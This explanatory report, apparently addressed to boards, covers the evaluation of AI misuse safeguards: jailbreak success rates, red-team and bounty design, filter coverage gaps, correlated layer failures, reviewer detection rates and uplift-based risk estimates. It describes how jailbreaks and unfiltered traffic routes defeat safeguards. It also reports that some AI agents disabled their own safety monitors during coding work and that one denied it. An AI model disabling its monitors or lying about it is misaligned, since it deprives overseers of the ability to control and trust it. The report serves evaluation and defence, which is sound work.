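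In the same study, Fable 5 was markedly more robust than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 lost most of that gain. FAR.AI's published results date from July 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all since released newer models, which need their own tests. Gray Swan, for example, tested Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November and estimated that a single jailbreak attempt had a 6.2% chance of working for biological-weapons requests.

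### Grading flaws by severity

A flaw count or a price, like an attack success rate, does not distinguish trivial jailbreaks from dangerous ones. To try to fix this, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that would score each one on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have |
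| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack it works for |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique |

The sum of the scores gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were five, one critical jailbreak would be more serious than 124 low ones combined, so a company with all 125 could fix every low one and still remove less than half the danger. Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think it is too low for the risk, but they may not lower it.

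A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. One that does so today rates as CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new.

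This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. But it makes trends harder to interpret, because a jailbreak's severity rating can fall even if the safeguard hasn't improved. For example, if a rival releases a model that will find the same software flaws for anyone who asks, jailbreaks of Anthropic's model will be rated less severe on this scale.

A technique can score zero on discoverability if a trusted person reports it and keeps it confidential. That score is accurate while the technique stays secret, but it can rise suddenly if the technique leaks. A board that receives a severity level should therefore also learn the date of the assessment and whether the developer has since blocked the technique.

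The scale is still a draft and covers only cyber jailbreaks, so it can't be used to grade the weapons-related flaws that Cunningham and colleagues counted. It also requires judgement at every step, and Anthropic has an interest in the result when it rates jailbreaks of its own models.

### Who is on the red team

How long or costly a safeguard is to break depends on who is trying to break it. Sharma and colleagues recruited a mixed group to attack a weapons filter, including professors, experienced contractors and motivated newcomers, and chose them partly for their ethical judgement. That is a responsible way to recruit, but it leaves out the people the filter is meant to stop.

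Pay affects how hard people try. The prototype's programme paid out $95,000, or about $20 for each estimated hour of work. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams shared $55,000 from the public demonstration, or about $15 an hour. People with rare skills could earn far more elsewhere, including from a government that wanted a jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues accept that larger incentives might have produced more powerful attacks.

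The design of the reward matters as well as its size. Participants earned money once an answer contained half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, so they had little reason to seek a complete one. The researchers found that the most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, not the classifiers. The difficulty of winning a bounty shows how hard the safeguard is to break only if the grading is very good.

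Test conditions can make a safeguard easier or harder to break than it would be in a real attack. In the public demonstration, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and updated the classifiers after a successful attack. These conditions helped the participants, so the 3,700 hours may understate how long a similar group would need in practice. Real attackers, however, have unlimited time and can keep a jailbreak secret instead of reporting it.

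Independence matters most when someone has to decide which results count. Four participants answered all eight questions in the demonstration. Anthropic ruled that one jailbreak was universal, one was borderline and two did not qualify under the contest's guidelines. Its reasons may be sound, but it was testing its own product and decided whether the headline number would be one, two or four. During the earlier programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced the result to a software error that let through text after the classifier had flagged it. Anthropic did not count this against the classifier, although a real attacker could have exploited the same error.

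Outside testers usually have some connection to the companies they test. The AI Security Institute works with developers to find and fix weaknesses, and did not name the two systems in its 40-fold comparison. FAR.AI had red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers for the company before ranking Anthropic's model among the two strongest, and based its Minimal Standard on defences that leading developers already used. Close contact gives testers better access and more relevant skills, and neither organisation's results look implausible. But a board that receives such a result as independent evidence should know who chose the attackers, who paid them and who could decide that a successful attack did not count.

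## Does a control that passed its tests still work in the deployed system?

A test result applies to a control as the testers configured it on the day of the test. In the running system, some traffic may bypass the control, some customers may have looser settings, and the supplier may have changed the model since. Any of these can make protection much weaker than it was in the test.

Evaluators try to narrow the gap between the system they test and the one that is deployed. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, asks developers for pre-release versions "as close to their deployment configuration as possible", including tools and safeguards.

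*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a paper on supervising agents, points out that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so tests before release can't cover it all. The live system needs its own measures. Some of these bear on risk, while others show only that the company is taking care.

| What goes wrong | Measure that reveals it | Bearing on risk |
|---|---|---|
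| Traffic bypasses the control | Coverage: the share of traffic or actions that the control checks | Direct |
| Settings differ between products or customers | Recall and false positive rate for each configuration | Direct |
| The model or filter changes | Retest after each change | The results bear on risk; the number of retests shows only diligence |
| The control stops running | Uptime: the share of requests on which it returned a decision | Direct if requests go through unchecked; otherwise only service suffers |
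| Nobody acts on alerts | Time from alert to action | Direct if the action stops continuing harm; closing the alert shows only diligence |
| Known flaws stay open | Time to fix | Direct if attackers can use the flaw in the meantime |

### Traffic that misses the control

Suppose the bank's fraud detector has a recall of 90%, but the mobile app sends its refund requests through an older connection that skips the detector. If the app carries 20% of requests and fraud is spread evenly, the detector catches 90% of 80%, or 72%, of all fraud. Fraudsters who discover the gap will move to the app. The detector might then catch almost nothing, even though its coverage would still be close to 80% and its tested recall 90%. A board therefore needs a list of the uncovered routes and what someone could do through them, as well as the coverage percentage.

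The detector's logs can't show its coverage, because they contain only the requests that reached it. The bank has to check each refund in a separate record, such as its payment ledger, for a matching detector decision.

A control may also be switched off after it passes its tests. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened their monitoring during coding work and that one then denied it (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). Operators should check a control's status through a channel that the monitored system cannot alter. For example, a separate program could send a harmless test event every few minutes and confirm that the expected alert arrives.

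### One model, several sets of safeguards

A control can cover all traffic and still apply different rules to different customers. Microsoft lets customers of its Azure cloud service set the severity levels at which its content filter acts, and advises them to do their own testing. According to an older version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation, the default safety settings did not apply to one model, the speech recogniser Whisper. A director who hears that the company uses Microsoft's filter still needs to know which settings it uses.

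To capture such differences, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration instead of once per model. For example, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so a single assessment could not describe both.

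GovAI also wants developers to specify how safeguards must strengthen as a model becomes more helpful for biological misuse, even within one capability tier. Developers should also report how they reassess whether safeguards are adequate when new findings emerge. GovAI recommends extra oversight where developers relax restrictions for vetted researchers. It acknowledges that current evaluations focus on model-level safeguards and leave out other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

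GovAI sketches how developers could combine results into overall "safeguard levels". A board could read these more easily than a dozen separate results, but an average could hide the weakest configuration, which an attacker would choose.

### Safeguards that change after the test

A product's safeguards can change while its name stays the same. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 52 models refused 398 risky biology requests, sending each request to each model ten times. It repeated the test on four of the models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first run, with the same requests and grading.

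| Model | Refused in May | Refused in July | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 |

The three large changes are too big to be chance. Even if the ten answers to each request are counted as one observation, the drop for Grok is about four times its standard error. A change in the automated graders is also an unlikely explanation, because scores on 144 harmless requests moved by about two points or less. Gemini's improvement coincided with new refusals by a filter in Google's programming interface, so the underlying model may not have changed. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* treats the shifts as evidence that developers modify the safeguards around their models, and argues for frequent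 evaluation.

The test used direct questions without jailbreaks and counted any substantive answer as a failure, even if it was inaccurate. GPT-5.5's lower score therefore doesn't show how much more dangerous the model became. But a company that relied on the May result would have been wrong about its supplier's safeguards by July.

Scheduled retests matter because a supplier may not announce its changes. If a safeguard can weaken on any day, a quarterly test leaves the fault undiscovered for about 45 days on average, and a weekly test for three or four. A weekly test can be small. Suppose a filter normally blocks 90% of planted attacks, and the company sends it 100 each week and investigates if it blocks fewer than 85. If the block rate fell to 75%, that week's test would detect the drop about 99% of the time. While the filter was working normally, the test would raise a false alarm about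 one week in 25.

Repeating old attacks shows only whether old fixes still work. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against both jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods and new automated attacks. A series of dated results is stronger evidence than a single test, for the same reason that a type 2 audit report, which covers a period, is stronger than a type 1 report, which covers a single date.

### Outages, alerts and fixes

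When a filter fails, the system can either hold requests until the filter recovers (failing closed) or let them through unchecked (failing open). If the filter is up 99.5% of the time, a system that fails open runs without it for about 3.6 hours a month. An attacker who could make the filter time out, perhaps by sending very long requests, could also choose when the system runs unfiltered.

A filter can fail on individual requests while its servers are running, so a company should measure uptime as a share of requests rather than hours. Microsoft advises developers to check each answer's filter result for errors. A company that counts those errors can calculate the share of answers that the filter may not have checked.

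A monitor that only raises alerts protects nobody until someone responds. Suppose the bank's monitor flags a fraudster at 6 p.m. on Friday, and the fraudster keeps taking a $900 refund every ten minutes. If an employee blocks the account within half an hour, the bank loses another $2,700. If nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, it loses about $340,000, although the monitor's recall is the same in both cases.

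The clock should stop when someone blocks the account, because staff can close alerts quickly without reading them. An average can hide the worst cases, so the bank should also report the slowest responses and the share of alerts that nobody investigated. For some harms, even an immediate response comes too late. For example, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed sessions only after they ended and sent suspicious ones to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*).

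The time to fix a flaw runs from its discovery until the fix works everywhere the flaw existed. A company that stops counting when engineers finish writing the fix may leave out weeks in which some customers still have the old version. A successful retest in each configuration is a better end point.

### When layers fail together

Companies often defend a weak control by pointing to the other controls around it. Suppose an input filter, the model's own refusals and an output filter each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they always miss the same attacks, 10% get through, as many as with one control alone.

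Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for layered safeguards, gives a formula for the cases in between. Let *γ* be the chance that a shared weakness defeats every layer at once, and let *ε*₁, *ε*₂ and *ε*₃ be the miss rates the rest of the time, when the layers fail independently. In the worst case, the chance that all three miss is

*γ* + (1 − *γ*) × *ε*₁ × *ε*₂ × *ε*₃.

If *γ* is 2% and each miss rate is 10%, this comes to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the figure for independent layers. A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower it only to 2.01%, while halving *γ* would lower it to about 1.1%. Once a system has several layers, making them less alike usually helps more than adding another.

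Eslamimehr lists shared training data, base models, content policies and infrastructure as reasons layers fail together. Buying from several suppliers may not solve the problem. The 52 models in Marshall and colleagues' study came from ten developers, yet most of them answered every risky question on one topic, which the study does not name for safety reasons. The more cautious models also tended to refuse nearly everything that less cautious ones refused, so a less cautious model would add little as a second check. These results concern separate models, not layers in one system, but they are a reason to doubt untested claims that layers fail independently.

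To measure the overlap between two filters, testers send both the same attacks and record each filter's decision separately. The second filter must see even the attacks that the first one blocked. Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks each filter misses 100, and 40 get past both. Independent filters would both miss only about 10. Eslamimehr's formula for two layers converts this into a correlation, *ρ*:

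share missed by both = *ε*₁*ε*₂ + *ρ* × √(*ε*₁(1 − *ε*₁)*ε*₂(1 − *ε*₂)).

Here 0.04 = 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*, so *ρ* is about 0.33. A board may find it easier to ask for the second filter's success rate on attacks that got past the first. That rate is 60%, compared with 90% on all attacks.

Pairwise correlations do not determine how often three layers fail together, so testers also have to count the attacks that beat all three. By the rule of three, showing that no more than 0.1% of attacks do so takes about 3,000 attacks, none of which gets through all three layers. Some of those attacks should be adaptive and target weaknesses the layers share.

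Adding a second classifier does not always give a company a second chance to catch an attack. In the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the second classifier saw only the traffic that the first had flagged, so an attack would get through if either stage missed it. If each stage independently missed 10% of the attacks it saw, the system would miss 19%. The design does save computing and reduce false positives.

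### What approval records leave out

Human approval is often the last layer of control. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Each approval leaves a record with a name, a time and a decision, but the number of approvals is only an activity measure, because it would be the same if the approver had read nothing. Review time is also an activity measure, because a reviewer can spend ten minutes on a request and still miss the error, although approving a complicated request in one second is a bad sign.

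*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch a coding agent's mistakes. Each of 36 participants used the agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, and participants could read the code, run it and question the agent.

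Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 usable cases (39%). They did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones in 65 of the 71 cases, so ordinary carelessness doesn't explain the misses. Many of these checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would show this, but rerunning the supplied example might not. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases but failed to recognise what it meant in five of them.

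High confidence did not mean that participants had caught the defect either. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent longer on the tasks where they caught it, an average of 10.8 minutes against 5.8, but some of that time probably went on fixing it. Requiring every reviewer to spend ten minutes would therefore not necessarily lead them to catch the defect.

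*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A company that introduced such an interface could report quicker reviews and more confident staff without catching any more errors.

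These experiments can't supply a recall figure for a particular company's approvers. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Some participants also said the tasks felt low-stakes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the research more generally for relying on artificial checking tasks. The results are still reason enough to measure detection directly rather than assume that a trained employee will notice problems.

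AI reviewers' ability to catch errors needs to be measured, just as human reviewers' does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time AI saves, tested an AI reviewer on drafts containing planted errors and limited how many figures it could look up. The reviewer caught none of the faulty drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. With only 25 faulty drafts at each limit, even the perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 11%. A record that the AI had reviewed a draft would look the same at every limit.

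### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Planted cases can measure the recall of reviewers as well as filters. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends this test. It also lists approvals per hour, time per item, queue age, and how often reviewers escalate or override decisions. Those figures can indicate that reviewers have too much work, but only the detection rate for planted errors estimates the share of errors they catch.

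Suppose the bank plants 60 fraudulent refunds in an approver's queue over three months and the approver refuses 45. The estimated recall is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 84%. The bank must make sure the planted refunds are never paid, even if the approver accepts them. It should also vary how hard the planted refunds are to spot.

Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying past cases. Reviewers first establish the right answers with plenty of time, and the company then compares those answers with the reviewers' decisions under a normal workload. A large difference suggests that the misses are caused by the workload rather than a lack of knowledge.

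The timing of planted errors can affect the result. Participants in the Dissanayake study fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the difference is only suggestive, but planting errors in clusters could make reviewers look more alert than they usually are. Feedback may help reviewers improve. The share of hidden defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their results from the first three tasks, although practice may explain some of the gain.

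If detection falls as the queue grows, Reid and colleagues recommend slowing the system, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers. The number of reviewers needed is hard to guess from an agent's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 tasks.

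## How can safeguard tests be turned into an estimate of risk?

Estimating risk from a safeguard test requires information the test can't supply, such as how many people will try to cause harm, how long they will keep trying and how much damage a success would do. Researchers published a method for this in 2025. The arithmetic is simple, but for catastrophic harms experts have to guess most of the inputs. No leading developer appears to have published a full estimate of how much its safeguards reduce such a risk.

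### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends that developers evaluate their safeguards against misuse in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, who the attackers are and what the developer is assuming. For example, a policy that forbids cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards stop users from getting help with them.
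2. List the safeguards, including those that keep dangerous people off the system and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, such as red-team results, and have outsiders collect or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it.

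Deciding whether safeguards are sufficient is the hardest part. A developer may know that its safeguards took 40 hours to break without knowing whether 40 hours is enough. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a later post by the AI Security Institute, says a key challenge is finding a measure of safeguards for which developers can set a threshold at a given level of risk.

### The example safety case

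The institute's staff and several collaborators proposed one solution, a safety case for a hypothetical developer. A safety case starts with a broad claim and breaks it down into smaller ones that people can check. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the developer's AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant does not raise expected harm of a certain kind above a threshold, *T*. The developer must first choose *T*, which could be a number of deaths or dollars a year.

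Three claims support the top one:

- The assistant can raise this kind of risk above *T* only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- The risk from that route stays below *T* as long as the safeguards operate and the developer follows its own procedures.
- The safeguards will stay in place.

If any of these claims is false, the argument fails. The case also covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, so a developer would need a separate argument about experts or governments.

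### Measuring how much safeguards slow an attacker

Specialists write a set of requests that a novice would need the assistant to answer. Red-team testers then try to get answers from the assistant with its safeguards on. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer without safeguards). Each tester's results are plotted as a curve showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time spent evading safeguards. The developer combines the curves and extends the trend beyond the end of the test.

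These curves are more informative than the time needed to find a first jailbreak. Suppose a tester takes 20 hours to find a first jailbreak for each of two safeguards. The first jailbreak is universal and gets every request answered, while the second works for only one request, and each new request takes another 20 hours. An attacker who needs 50 answers would spend 20 hours on the first safeguard and 1,000 hours on the second, but a report giving only the time to the first jailbreak would make them look equally strong.

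Clymer and colleagues try to make the red team more dangerous than a real novice. Its members should be more skilled, and they can attempt the requests in any order and buy jailbreaks on the black market. The developer pays them for success. They should not own shares in the company, because shareholders might profit if the safeguards seemed strong.

Account bans need a separate test. If the developer banned testers during the main test, they would spend much of their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. The developer therefore tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds a delay to their time for each occasion. A different team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If this takes three days and the developer would have banned a tester four times, it adds 12 days. The team cannot lawfully use stolen identities, so experts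 must estimate how much faster a criminal would be.

### The uplift model

Uplift here means the risk that the assistant adds. To estimate it, Clymer and colleagues compare a world without the assistant to one in which novices can use it. In either world, the annual risk is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The chance of success after investing time *t* is *p*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) describes how common attempts of each length are. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts, so risk is the number of attempts times the expected damage times this average.

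The uplift of the assistant with its safeguards is

*U* = *R*(with safeguards) − *R*(no assistant).

Only the success curve *p*(*t*) differs between the two terms. The paper's formula for the risk with no assistant contains the curve for an assistant without safeguards. This must be a misprint, because it would mean that releasing the assistant could never increase risk.

The red team's results determine how far the safeguards shift the success curve:

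*p*(with safeguards, at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(without safeguards, at time *r*/*Q*).

Here *r* is the number of requests fulfilled, *Q* is the number a novice would make each week without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) is the total time spent evading safeguards to get *r* requests fulfilled. For example, a novice who makes 10 requests a week would need two weeks for 20 requests without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds another two weeks, the novice has the same chance of success after four weeks as they would have had after two weeks without safeguards.

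### An invented example

Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack. Five give up after 4 weeks and five after 26 weeks, and the safeguards double the time needed to make any amount of progress. These numbers are invented.

| | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in 4 weeks | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Chance of success in 26 weeks | 1% | 10% | 5% |
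| Expected successes a year | 0.055 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

The chances of success in the last column are the same as an attacker would have after 2 and 13 weeks with no safeguards to evade. The expected number of successes with safeguards is 5 × 0.002 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.26.

Without safeguards, the assistant adds 0.495 expected successes a year (0.55 − 0.055). With them, it adds 0.205. The safeguards therefore remove about 59% of the added risk, but the total risk is still nearly five times what it would be without the assistant. If each success caused $1 billion of damage, the assistant would add $205 million of expected harm a year. A developer with a threshold of $100 million could not release it.

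The absolute risk depends heavily on the number of attempts and the damage from each success, but the 59% does not, because both cancel out of the fraction. If 100 people a year made attempts instead of ten, the assistant would add about two successes a year with the same safeguards. A board told only that safeguards remove 59% of the added risk would not know whether the remaining risk was tolerable.

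Safeguards that work by delaying attackers also protect better against impatient ones. In the example, they remove 89% of the added risk from four-week attempts but only 56% from 26-week attempts.

A universal jailbreak could remove most of this protection. If a novice could find one in about seven hours, as the AI Security Institute's expert did, and it kept working, a 26-week project would finish about one working day late, and the safeguards would remove almost none of the added risk. Bans and regular fixes matter so much in this model because they force the attacker to spend that time repeatedly.

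### Testing the six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues state six assumptions behind the uplift model. They accept that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing inputs that overstate the risk.

| Assumption | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|
| Only attempts lasting at least two weeks can succeed | One conversation might supply the only thing an attacker lacks |
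| The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | A capable assistant or a published jailbreak could attract more attackers |
| Attempts are independent | Attackers may share a jailbreak |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It could also make a successful attack more damaging |
| Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | They could ask only for what they can't find elsewhere, or disguise their questions |
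| Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more | With a working jailbreak, they could collect months of answers before anyone fixed it |

The estimate depends least on the assumption that attempts are independent. The expected number of successes is the sum of each attempt's chance of success, even if the attempts are linked. But links between attempts make it more likely that several will succeed in the same year.

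The fixed number of attempts is a more serious problem. If the assistant attracted another ten attackers, the expected successes with safeguards would double to 0.52, almost as many as the original ten would achieve without safeguards. Research on cybercrime suggests that AI affects more than the chance of success. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks from estimates by experts and by language models standing in for experts. In these models, AI increased the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack, and none of the four was the main cause of the added risk in every scenario. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and weapons may differ from cybercrime. But the result is a good reason to test what happens when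 *a* and *D* rise too.

The two-week minimum is also open to doubt. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic similarly assumes that biological weapons would take a non-expert months of work and dozens of queries, but acknowledges that someone might instead draw up a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his review *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), considers this plausible because an attacker may have only one or two bottlenecks, which a single conversation could remove. Clymer and colleagues accept that their kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm.

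It is also hard to define "no assistant" when attackers can use other companies' models. If those models are part of the baseline, the risk added by any one assistant may look small. Every developer could then truthfully report a small added risk while the total risk was large. Anthropic therefore assesses both the risk its models add to that from other developers and what the risk would be if all developers had similar models and practices.

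### The promise to respond within a month

The hypothetical developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below *T*. It continues red-teaming after release because safeguards can weaken. If a test predicts that the risk will exceed *T*, the developer must correct the problem within one month by improving the safeguards or restricting access.

Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made every safeguard useless. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to exceed *T* because attackers needed time to exploit the jailbreak. A one-month response would therefore be fast enough. But the simulation assumes the jailbreak attracts no new attackers, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

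The month to respond also starts only when the developer notices the problem. In the simulation, a developer that took ten weeks to notice and another month to respond would be too late.

Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks of its weapons safeguards would be available for no more than about one day in every five to ten. By February 2026, it knew of no such public jailbreak since it launched the safeguards in May 2025. But the jailbreaks that its bounty programme and outside testers found privately took longer to fix than it had hoped.

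A later and more worrying disclosure is that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from its contractors for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that about 50,000 people were involved and that the traffic escaped the classifiers because it was labelled "internal use". Probably few of these people wanted a weapon, but the incident undermines the claim that safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support that claim partly by arguing that nobody outside the developer is likely to be both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. In this case the developer itself left them off by mistake, for far longer than a month.

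### Why a board needs results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that test results with or without safeguards can mislead when reported alone. In the invented example, 0.26 expected successes with safeguards could describe a dangerous assistant with fairly good safeguards or a weaker assistant with none. If the safeguards failed, the dangerous assistant's figure would rise to 0.55, while the weaker one's would stay the same. A board that knew only the 0.55 would know how bad a safeguard failure could be, but not how much protection the safeguards provide.

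FAR.AI illustrated the point in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* with four models that were current in early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 answered 70% to 75% of questions correctly on a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge, so that test alone would have made them look equally dangerous. But when FAR.AI turned the questions into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it scored only 45% on the knowledge test, so a failure of its safeguards would probably have mattered less than a failure of o1's.

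FAR.AI had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so it used questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. It also chose its pass marks arbitrarily. The exercise demonstrates the reasoning, but its results can't be used to judge the models now on sale.

Companies differed at the time in whether they reported results with safeguards, without them, or both. According to FAR.AI, OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic published results for a version of Claude 3.5 that rarely refused requests, but none with safeguards on. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards.

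Having both results is still not enough if they come from different kinds of test. Anthropic's February report includes a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the 25% scored by people with only the internet, although every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic tests its safeguards separately, through its bounty programme, which measures how many harmful questions participants can get answered. The two results can't be subtracted from each other because one is a score for a plan and the other is a number of questions. The uplift model converts both into a chance of success, but only with experts' help.

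Both results should also be for the same model. Anthropic used Opus 4's result from the planning trial and did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered.

### What estimates have people published?

Outside researchers have estimated how much AI could raise the risk of a deliberate epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report published by GovAI, considers an AI system that helps many more science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack. It estimates that such a system might raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

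In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 general forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. These results are fairly close to GovAI's, but they are still judgements about an event with almost no precedent. Both studies also concern hypothetical abilities, so neither estimates the risk of a particular product with its safeguards.

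Superforecasters, who are people with strong records of prediction, and specialists in biosecurity or virology tried to predict the results of a trial that measured how much language models helped people with laboratory work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, the superforecasters were more accurate. This casts some doubt on the example safety case, which lists only "Expert assessment" as evidence for several of its claims, including that the uplift model's assumptions are conservative.

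The forecasters also expected that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in laboratory performance, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Developers should not assume that results from laboratory tests or planning exercises translate directly into risk.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to express several companies' risk thresholds as expected harm, by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too weak to support a number. For cybercrime, they used an estimate of $500 billion in existing harm a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. Their evidence was weakest on how much harm depends on the way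 a company releases its model, for example through a public service or only to vetted customers. A board needs to know something close to this about safeguards, but Anterola and colleagues used their own illustrative assumptions for it.

Anthropic has come closer than other developers to publishing an estimate. In February 2026 it rated the risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe involving known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It did not convert this rating into probabilities with and without safeguards.

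According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report puts the chance that any one well-resourced group attempts to develop a newly designed weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Mowshowitz reports overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would correspond to about ten such groups. He thinks even 1 in 50 is too low.

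The two ends of that range differ by a factor of 400. Anthropic's February report cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. For an event that damaging, the range implies expected harm of $80 million to $32 billion a year. These figures also cover the whole threat, so a reader cannot tell how much of it the safeguards remove.

### What critics say, and how far they are right

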